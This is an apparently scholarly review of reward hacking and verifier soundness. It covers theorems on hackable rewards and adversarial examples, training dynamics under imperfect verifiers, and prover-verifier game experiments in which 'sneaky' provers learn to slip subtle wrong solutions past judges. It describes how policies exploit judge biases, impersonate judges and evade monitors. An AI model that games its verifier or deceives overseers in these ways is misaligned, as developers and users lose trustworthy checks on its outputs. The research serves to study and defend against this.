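Suppose that one sample in a million from a given prover is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A short training run might draw 512 samples at each of 150 steps, or 76,800 samples. If the policy did not change during the run, the chance of drawing at least one accepted error would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰, or about 7%. With a million samples, it would be about 63%. A developer could easily see no failures in the short run and many in a longer one with the same verifier.

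Now suppose the rate is 2⁻⁸⁰, as it would be if the judge accepted any answer containing a particular random 80-bit code. A prover that drew a billion samples a second for a century would have about a 3 in a million chance of hitting the code. A great many accepted errors exist, but no feasible blind search will find one.

The search would be much easier if the judge's score rose a little with every correct bit. The prover could start from any code, flip one bit at a time and keep the changes that raised the score, which would give it the whole code after at most 80 flips. The judge would accept the same number of errors with or without this guidance, and they would be just as rare under random sampling.

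Language-model judges often provide guidance of this kind. The DeepMind judge read each solution eight times, so a solution that fooled it twice earned more than one that never did. A single accept-or-reject verdict can also guide a policy if near misses sometimes pass, because training then makes the policy produce more near misses and more answers close to them. A judge's bias toward confident prose probably guides a policy in this way, since confidence can increase gradually, whereas an error triggered only by a secret code would not.

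How often a prover must find a verifier's error depends on the prover's goal. To get one back door accepted, it needs to succeed only once. A policy in training must produce the output that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it. In controlled experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the damage was greater when the policy produced this trigger more often at the start.

### What optimisation rewards

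Training on a verifier's verdicts makes accepted answers more common, but some accepted answers may be wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when these wrong answers become more common. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a policy on the results of automated checks. They assumed that the verifier is frozen and accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward, without sampling noise.

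Let G be the correct answers, H the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and N the answers that it rejects. The reward is the total probability of G and H, which cannot fall under these assumptions. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Then q grows exactly when

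(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they already are, so they reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This could happen if a policy learned to write more polished solutions and the accepted errors were the most polished.

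In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three answers, one from each group, with a separate adjustable score for each. The expression then reduces to 2q − 1, so the accepted error gains on the correct answer only if it started out more likely. A policy that starts with 10% on the correct answer and 1% on the accepted error will shift towards the correct answer, and one that starts with those figures reversed will shift towards the error. A language model's answers share parameters, so the first term can change the outcome in either direction.

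Premise 3 is therefore true of accepted answers as a whole, but not always of accepted errors. The harmful case occurs in practice. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model against an imperfect verifier, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

The last premise, that a stronger prover searches more of the space, treats ability and optimisation pressure as the same thing, but a large model may search very little. Ability can even reduce the danger during training, because a policy that already solves most problems has many correct answers to reinforce and few errors. But Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of stronger models tend to be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers and only 17% of a stronger one's. The four premises leave out the possibility that a more capable prover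 can be more dangerous without searching at all.

### Can any imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

Some researchers cite theorems to support the argument. The theorem most relevant to training is in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). They call a proxy reward *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward.

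In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because it never scores a set above one that the owner strictly prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers.

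Even the better proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected reward is 1.2 under both the proxy and the owner's values. If it always cleans the attic and kitchen instead, it earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the owner's values, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that has volume, meaning roughly that the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions slope in different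 directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also form a set with volume.

The theorem's conclusion is easy to see for a judge that accepts even one wrong answer, because the judge scores a policy that always gives that answer higher than one that gives a correct answer half the time and a rejected answer otherwise. But the theorem doesn't show whether a given judge has such an error, how rare the error is, or whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition also counts policies that training is very unlikely to discover. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The claim that learned rewards are hackable is well supported, but whether they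 can be safely optimised depends on how much optimisation takes place.

They also proved a more hopeful result, that for any finite set of policies there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding a degenerate case, in which the policies' visits to states and actions all lie on a single line. The finite case applies when a developer uses a judge only to choose among five finished models, because the judge has to rank just those five correctly. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the developer's judge may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that the guarantee does not extend to errors in a model of how the world responds to actions. A verifier that scores plans by simulating their results could have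 such errors.

### Does geometry make errors inevitable?

Image classifiers are notorious for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a tiny change pushes into the wrong class. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that for some problems no classifier can avoid them. Their simplest result concerns points on a sphere in n dimensions. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the sphere, and draw a random member of that class. With probability at least

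1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)r²/2),

the classifier either mislabels the point or gives a different label to some point within distance r of it. V is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole sphere.

If n is 1,000 and the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2. The probability is then already above 99% at a distance of 0.1, compared with a distance of 3.14 between opposite points on the sphere. This is because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a half-sphere lies close to its edge.

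The guarantee disappears when the class is more concentrated. If its members occupy only a thousandth of the sphere, V is 1,000 and the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing at that distance. Shafahi and colleagues found that concentration matters more than the number of dimensions. Handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than small colour photographs, which are described by 3,072 numbers but vary in more complicated ways. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem make up a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so the concentrated case seems closer to a judge's situation, although nobody knows how to calculate V for text.

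The theorem is hard to apply to judges for two further reasons. First, it counts any nearby change of label as an adversarial example, even if the change is right. A perfect arithmetic checker that accepts 41 and rejects 31 would have such an example, because the two answers differ by one character. Second, the theorem covers the class to which the classifier assigns at most half the space. A judge rejects most strings, so this class is the correct answers. The theorem would then show that correct answers lie close to answers the judge rejects, but a soundness failure is a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

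*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a theorem about Gaussian noise that links how often errors occur to how close they are. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of randomly perturbed copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation σ in each of 1,000 dimensions. At least half of those copies then lie within 2.33σ of an error, although a typical copy is about 32σ from the original image. An attacker that knows which way to move therefore needs only a small step to reach an error that random sampling finds once in a hundred attempts. Text has no such smooth space of small steps unless the attacker works with a model's internal numbers, so the result is at best an analogy for a prover that submits words.

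Shafahi and colleagues themselves say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change to the input. They also note that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute, which is the situation with the 80-bit code.

### Are small networks bound to be brittle?

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looks especially bad for small verifiers. It concerns a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions. The model's *Lipschitz constant* is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, so a low value means that the model is smooth everywhere. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be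 at least of order

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for how closely it fits. A smooth fit therefore needs about n × d parameters, whereas about n are enough merely to fit the data. A model with a hundredth of the parameters needed for a smooth fit must be roughly ten times as steep somewhere.

Training a small model to imitate a large one doesn't avoid the problem. Bubeck and Sellke show that imitation can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the large model's size. This matters for developers who compress a good judge so that it takes less compute to run.

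They compared the law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, in which robustness appeared between about 200,000 and three million parameters. The law suggested that a robust classifier would need between one and ten million. For the ImageNet collection of photographs, it suggested 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robust networks of the time had. They called these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because they had to guess the effective dimension of the images and the amount of noise.

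The theorem relates a model's size to its own training data and does not involve the prover. Whether a verifier with 7 billion parameters has enough for its data does not depend on whether the prover has 1 billion parameters or a trillion. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer larger verifiers, but no reason to expect failure at any particular ratio of prover size to verifier size.

The theorem also applies only to models that have fitted the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention that a developer could avoid the conclusion by stopping training when the model reaches the noise level. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the model is steep somewhere, not that wrong answers pass there. The perfect arithmetic checker is extremely steep, because changing one digit reverses its verdict, while a very smooth judge may accept 31 because it is close to the correct answer, 41.

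Later papers have removed several assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops a condition on how the inputs are distributed, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the losses commonly used to train classifiers. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) allows, among other things, training examples that depend on one another. It still assumes that the model fits its data below the noise level.

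### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) states that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to deciding whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that developers build alignment into the architecture, with a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar result by Agarwal, that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For feed-forward networks, the same check is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

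*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves and to weak overseers. For any verifier that inspects a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approves the system if it finds nothing wrong, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. He concludes that an overseer weak enough to be tractable will miss violations, while one strong enough to detect them is too complex to certify.

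The construction is correct, but it works only if the system has advance access to the inputs the verifier will inspect. A verifier that draws its test inputs at random and keeps them secret would catch that system almost at once. Secrecy helps much less against a system that misbehaves on one input in a trillion, so rare triggers remain a concern. That concern comes from their rarity and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

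More importantly, these results concern certifying a whole program over all its inputs, while a judge usually checks one finished answer. A judge can notice that 5, 8 and 28 do not add up to 31 without deciding whether any program halts. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying a single fixed, finite system is decidable, although it may take too long to be feasible. The results apply more directly to a judge that reviews code, because it has to determine what a program will do on every input.

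For programs, Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that always gives a verdict and is always right. A verifier can reject whatever it can't settle, as compilers do when they check types, though this means rejecting some harmless programs. To get its code accepted, a prover then has to write code that the verifier can check.

### Keeping errors out of reach

The simplest defence is to limit the search. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A developer can limit optimisation by capping the number of samples, stopping training early or penalising the policy for moving away from its starting model. If accepted errors are rare and nothing guides the policy towards them, a cap on samples may be enough on its own.

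A penalty on distance protects less than one might expect. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. If the policy's chance of giving an accepted error rises from a to b, then D must be at least

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

When a is one in a million, a limit of D = 1 still allows b to reach about 9.5%. When a is 2⁻⁸⁰, it allows about 2%. A policy that had the 80-bit code could therefore use it in one answer out of 50 without exceeding the limit. The policy doesn't do so because it cannot find the code.

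Restricting the format of answers can make the premise of a vast output space false. If the DeepMind judge had seen only a final number, the policy could not have impersonated anyone. But the judge would have lost reasoning that might have helped it check the answer, and the policy could still have submitted a wrong number. A small output space also makes the remaining errors easy to find. With four options, one of them correct, a prover needs at most three attempts to find a wrong option that the judge accepts, if one exists. A restricted format is most useful when it lets the developer test every possible answer or replace the judge with an exact check.

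A verifier can also abstain. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the standard rule for a verifier that assigns each answer a probability of being correct. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as abstaining, the verifier should accept only answers with a probability above 99%. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 99% of the answers scored at 99% are correct, raising this threshold never makes the accepted answers less reliable.

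Optimisation can break that condition, because a policy may learn to write wrong answers that score above 99%. Raising the threshold makes such answers harder to find, but not necessarily impossible. Abstention works best when the verifier can detect answers unlike those it was tested on and gives them low scores, however persuasive they are. This reduces completeness, because a stronger prover's correct answers may also be unfamiliar.

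Finally, the developer can update the verifier as errors are found, so that the policy no longer has a fixed target. But someone has to notice the errors, and Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot reveal them. The record contains the prompts, answers, verdicts and everything calculated from these. Since correctness plays no part in producing it, the record has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. No monitor that uses only the record can tell these cases apart, and no adjustment based on it is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that any combination of the accepted answers could be wrong. A person who read the transcripts and saw a policy impersonating its judge would recognise the problem, but only by using knowledge from outside the record.

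Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted answers to find their true labels. They used these labels to correct the policy's training rather than to retrain the verifier, and this reversed the fall in correctness in their language-model experiment. Audits find common errors quickly, but if one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong, finding the first error takes 1,000 audits on average. Auditors are therefore likely to discover a blind spot only after training has made it common. That may be soon enough if the developer can restore an earlier version of the policy, but not if the first wrong answer accepted does irreversible harm.

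## What happened when verifiers of different sizes were trained against larger provers?

A developer who has gold labels can look for a verifier's errors by training a prover to get wrong answers accepted, labeling the prover's answers, retraining the verifier on them and repeating the process. Researchers call this a *prover-verifier game*, and they have run it with provers that had up to 10,000 times the verifier's training compute.

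### A rule that survived attack

Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021, using small networks. The verifier earned a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earned one whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that answer was wrong.

They showed that the order of play matters. If the prover must commit to a strategy first, the verifier can learn from any message that reveals the truth, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. The outcome is better if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, and the prover then chooses its best reply. Under their assumptions, the stable outcomes of that game are exactly the prover-verifier pairs in which the verifier is complete and sound.

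In the simpler of their two tasks, the prover sees a single bit and sends the verifier one token. Its goal is to make the verifier answer 1 every time. It cannot send the token "1" when the bit is 0, or the token "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several meaningless tokens. The verifier sees only the token, so the sound rule is to answer 1 if and only if the token is "1", and the verifier learned this rule. The other task was the search for a coloured plus sign described earlier.

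A verifier can learn to recognise a prover's habits instead of checking its claims, so high accuracy during training would have proved little. Anil and colleagues therefore attacked frozen verifiers, both by training the prover further and by optimising its messages directly. Either attack lets the prover drop a habit that the verifier had learned to recognise.

Recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepted, was 1.0 in every test. Precision was 1.0 for the verifiers trained in the game, except against directly optimised messages in the plus-sign task, where it was 0.99. Verifiers trained for comparison alongside fully cooperative provers had a precision of 0.0.

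The captions call the precision figure specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers. Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true, which cannot be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. If the figure is specificity, the false-positive rate under attack depended almost entirely on which prover the verifier trained with. It was at most about 1% after training in the game and 100% after cooperative training.

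Both tasks are unusually easy to check, though, and the attacks cannot rule out false proofs that are merely hard to find.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in 2024, using provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The same prover model had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its *helpful* role and incorrect ones in its *sneaky* role. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid.

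In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on labelled solutions to score correct ones above incorrect ones, then froze it and trained the prover against it by reinforcement learning. Before the next round, they reset both models to their original weights and kept only the collection of solutions, adding the latest prover's to it. The verifier thus commits first in each round and the prover responds, as in the favourable version of the 2021 game. The two models trained on separate halves of the problem set, which included 100,000 synthetic problems.

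The main reward compares a solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of that batch. The prover earns

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky),
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role,
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

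A sneaky prover therefore gains nothing from an error that the verifier finds less convincing than average.

A simpler reward worked less well. It gave the prover the verifier's score for any solution that suited its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had quickly developed different styles. Since helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier could do well in training by recognising the style. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training under the simpler reward, but was close to guessing by the last round under the main one.

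With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps in later rounds, and its errors became harder to see. A high-scoring wrong solution from round 0 added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. One from round 3 calculated how much paint two flatmates needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step followed correctly from that error, making each flatmate's share $100 instead of $75.

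The researchers also showed solutions to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds. In an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, participants became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot may be flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and could have learned or tired. If the effect is real, the better verifier pushed the prover towards errors that people also miss.

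### Which verifiers became harder to fool?

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of other sizes, which they give only as fractions of the prover's pretraining compute. The rounds went much the same way for verifiers with 1/1,000 to about 1/63 of that compute (10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸).

When the verifier was 1/10,000 the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nonsense. One prover, when asked the age of a girl's father, answered that he had paid 385 dollars. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round.

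The paper offers a conjecture for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, however much it trains. A verifier as large as the prover may be too similar to it, which makes it easier for the sneaky prover to simulate the verifier's mistakes. To test the second conjecture, one could check whether an equally large verifier from a different model family does better.

The researchers acknowledge that poor settings could also explain both failures. They tuned one important setting, how much of the verifier's training data came from each earlier round, for the verifier at 1/1,000 and used the same value for the others.

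Another set of runs gives some reason to suspect the settings or the form of the game. In these runs the prover had no roles and only maximised the verifier's score, until fewer than 20% of its training answers were correct. The researchers then added its solutions to the verifier's training data and began another round. For verifiers from 1/10,000 of the prover's size up to equal size, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained most. Those at either extreme again did worse, but training still helped them somewhat, which counts against the idea that a verifier at 1/10,000 cannot learn to check anything.

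### Three attacks on frozen verifiers

The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights during ordinary training, which might have slowed the sneaky one down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore took the verifiers from five rounds of training and attacked each with new provers that had no helpful role.

| Attack | The prover earns | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | The reward described above, sneaky role only | 95% of answers are wrong, and they score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
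| Simpler reward | The verifier's score if the answer is wrong, otherwise a fixed penalty | As above |
| Score only | The verifier's score, whether the answer is right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of answers are correct |

The score-only attack most resembles ordinary training with a judge, in which nobody asks the policy to deceive. It succeeds only if wrong answers score higher than right ones.

No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps when the verifier was 1/100 of the prover's size. When it was 1/1,000 of the prover's size, the main-reward and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4. The verifier that was ten times larger therefore needed several fewer rounds of training. In general, attacks took longer on larger verifiers and on verifiers from later rounds.

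This is encouraging evidence about a prover with 100 times the verifier's compute, but an attack counted as a success only if the sneaky prover's wrong answers scored as well on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. Suppose the correct answers average 3.0, the wrong answers average 2.9, and a developer accepts anything above 2.5. Most of the wrong answers could pass, yet the attack would count as a failure. The experiment measured how much optimisation pressure it takes to close the gap in scores, not the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

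Resistance to one kind of attack did not always carry over to another. The verifiers trained in the runs without roles became harder for score-only provers to fool, but their resistance to provers trained with the other two rewards only sometimes rose over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete and would add common attacks from jailbreak research, including some that use the verifier's internal values.

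In a further test, the verifier chose the best of n solutions from the helpful prover, half of which were correct. The researchers sampled as many as 2,560 solutions per problem. At every n, verifiers from later in training, paired with provers from later in training, chose a correct solution more often. This tests a verifier against heavy sampling, but only from a prover trained to give correct solutions.

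### Ratio or absolute size?

The experiment varied only the verifier's size, so every result that appears to depend on the ratio between prover and verifier size could equally depend on the verifier's absolute size. The results therefore don't support a general rule that a verifier can be 100 times smaller than its prover, or perhaps 1,000 times smaller with enough training.

The two readings imply very different verifier sizes for larger provers. If the prover's size is set at 100, the verifier that resisted all the attacks after round 0 has size 1. For a new prover of size 10,000, a developer would need a verifier of size 100 if robustness depends on the ratio. If it depends on absolute size, perhaps because a model needs a certain minimum size to follow grade-school arithmetic, the verifier of size 1 would still be good enough. Training the same verifiers against a second, much larger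 prover would help to decide between the two readings.

The failure at equal size is the only result that the verifier's absolute size explains badly. A larger verifier should be at least as good at checking arithmetic, so if poor settings didn't cause the failure, the cause probably lies in the verifier's relation to the prover. But the size ratio was most favourable to the verifier in this case, so the failure doesn't support the usual worry that a verifier fails because it is too small relative to the prover.

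Kirchner and colleagues also attacked with new provers that were no stronger than those in the training game, so they raised the search limit B to 8,000 steps but left the strength limit S unchanged. This is consistent with how they restrict soundness to a single model family. They argue that a developer needs to trust only the kind of model it asks for answers. That is reasonable for a developer who trains a new verifier for every new prover, but it doesn't help one who wants to keep an old verifier. It also leaves open the "upwards" generalisation that Anil and colleagues wanted.

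The math problems were easy and their solutions follow a standard form, so the capability gap between provers and verifiers may have been much smaller than the size ratio suggests.

The whole procedure depends on gold labels, which Kirchner and colleagues used to train the verifier, reward the prover and decide whether an attack had succeeded. They expect the method to be less useful where labels are very hard to get. They hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions in labelled subjects might also do so in unlabelled ones, but they could not test this with a single dataset.

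### Letting the verifier ask questions

In OpenAI's game, the prover gives the verifier a finished solution to score. Hammond and Adam-Day tested games in which the verifier can question one or more provers before deciding.

The first task was to tell whether two small graphs, with 7 to 11 points each, have the same pattern of connections. The researchers could control how hard each pair was for a verifier working alone, because a standard procedure takes a known number of rounds to tell the graphs apart, and a network with too few layers cannot carry it out. A verifier that could question the prover could instead pick a random point in one graph and ask for a matching point in the other. With this protocol, verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly.

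Hammond and Adam-Day then varied the verifier's width and depth, and compared the trained prover with one that answered at random. Larger verifiers did better, and the smallest failed. The trained prover helped most with verifiers of intermediate size, which could not solve the task alone but could learn to solve it by asking questions. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' first conjecture, that a verifier needs some minimum ability before a prover can help it. However, the trained prover had learned alongside the verifier, and one trained afterwards to exploit the frozen verifier might have done more damage.

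In the second task, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program matched an English description. For each of 4,877 programming problems, the researchers used a correct program and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug took seven single-character edits. They trained both models for eight rounds by *expert iteration*, fine-tuning each model on the conversations that had earned it a reward.

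Every protocol improved modestly on a verifier trained without a prover. The two best protocols raised accuracy by around 11%. In one, the verifier could ask a single prover several questions. In the other, it could question two provers that could not communicate with each other. A single message from one prover helped less. So most of the benefit came from being able to ask questions, and the second prover added little to average accuracy.

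A verifier can become more accurate without becoming harder to fool. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the advantage of the two best protocols over the others to verifiers that rejected fewer correct programs (a lower false-negative rate), which is an improvement in completeness.

They assessed soundness by running each protocol ten times on every test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier working alone, and questioning two provers did best. But the measure is lenient. If a prover fools the verifier on some program 70% of the time, that program has only about a 3% chance of being counted. The prover also did no further search during the ten runs, and the count includes correct programs that the verifier always rejected.

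Over the ten runs, the trained verifier working alone was nearly always right about some programs and nearly always wrong about others. For most verifiers that talked to a prover, accuracy on individual programs stayed more spread out between these extremes, so repeating the question has a better chance of correcting their errors.

The ranking of the protocols depends partly on the training method. At the start, the verifier working alone accepted few programs. Expert iteration kept only the runs in which it had guessed correctly, so its training data contained few examples of acceptance and it came to accept even fewer programs. Hammond and Adam-Day tried replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in a share of the runs, starting at 80% and falling to zero. This made the verifier working alone much more accurate and reduced the number of programs on which each protocol always failed.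 A gain of around 11% over a badly trained baseline therefore overstates how much the conversation contributes.

The code experiment used only one pair of language models, so it provides no evidence about the effect of different size ratios between prover and verifier. It does extend the training game to a harder task than grade-school arithmetic, and its verifier faces a practical problem that a short calculation can't solve.

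### A replication with open models

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated OpenAI's game with models that anyone can download. The prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. They changed several details to speed up training, such as telling the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

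The main pattern appeared again. In round 4 the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, even after eight passes through the training problems, and Kim and Lee stopped there. The verifier may have become robust, but the prover may also have been a weak attacker. It solved few problems in its helpful role, and Kim and Lee trained only a very small set of added parameters. Attacking the frozen verifier with separate provers, as Kirchner and colleagues had, would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but Kim and Lee did not do this.

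Their result is useful because the prover and verifier come from different families, which suggests the game does not require them to be scaled versions of one design. It is weak evidence on the similarity conjecture, since the verifier was also much smaller than the prover. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, which falls in the wide gap between 1/63 and equal size in OpenAI's main experiment. However, OpenAI measured size by compute, so the ratios may not be comparable.

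Kim and Lee also tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of the prover's size. The provers' solutions became only slightly easier to follow. Kim and Lee call the experiment preliminary, and they judged the solutions by eye. The result may be an early sign that the verifier was too small. However, OpenAI's verifiers worked despite being far smaller relative to their provers, so a fixed minimum ratio of verifier to prover size probably doesn't explain it. An absolute minimum verifier size would fit both results better, as would a difference in how well the two companies' small models handle arithmetic.

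Kim and Lee's main aim was to reduce the accuracy the prover loses by playing the game. OpenAI's helpful prover solved about 60% of test problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In Kim and Lee's version of the same game, the helpful prover solved 22.3% and the model trained only to be correct solved 57.0%. They avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier could check them, without changing the answers. This kept accuracy at 56.9%. A sneaky version of the rewriting model, which argued for wrong answers, needed more steps to find convincing ones in the second round than in the first.

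After eight rounds, the sneaky rewriter had become concise. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task was to find the total. The rewriter correctly worked out 126 for today but gave that as the answer, leaving out the final addition, which would have given 168. Wang's policy had also worked out each part correctly and gone wrong only at the total.

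*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested newer models, Sonnet 4.6 against Haiku 4.5, on graduate-level science questions, but it only prompted the models and did not train them. Training Sonnet against a frozen Haiku, then training Haiku on the results, would show whether the gains OpenAI found on grade-school problems extend to these questions.

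## Does the capability gap or the verifier's own quality decide how badly it is fooled?

OpenAI's experiment with helpful and sneaky provers changed the verifier's size but never the prover's, so its results fit two explanations of why some verifiers are fooled less badly than others. On the *gap account*, how badly a verifier is fooled depends on the difference between its skill and the prover's. Kenton and colleagues express this view when they write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On the *judge account*, how badly a verifier is fooled depends on its own quality, whichever prover it faces. A developer must improve the verifier every time the prover improves if the gap account is right, but one good verifier might serve for several generations of provers if the judge account is right.

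Most experiments cannot separate the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's own quality. Using a better judge with the same policy raises both the judge's quality and its lead over the policy, so either could explain a drop in hacking. The DeepMind team's finding that a weakened judge sped up hacking is ambiguous for the same reason. Using a better policy with the same judge changes the gap, but the new policy may also learn at a different speed and will write fewer wrong answers. A crossed design avoids much of this trouble. Suppose skill could be measured on a simple scale, and a judge at 9 faced a policy at 7 while a judge at 5 faced a policy at 3. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the judges should do equally well if the gap is what matters, but the judge at 9 should do better if the judge's own quality is what matters.

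### Larger policies against the same verifier

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varying the prover and the verifier separately. Their verifiers were reward models, which are language models that output a single score instead of a written verdict. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy, the prover, against each one. As optimisation continued, the true score rose at first and later fell.

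Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The constant α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For example, if a larger reward model raises α/β from 2 to 3, d can grow about 2.7 times as large before the true score starts to drop. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their mix of size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

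Gao and colleagues then compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which were 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from training. But the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model much sooner. The result is evidence against the view that the capability gap decides how badly a verifier is fooled, but it comes from only two policy sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. Wang writes that they mentioned contrary internal findings on policy size,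 but their remark is about how much data a reward model needs.

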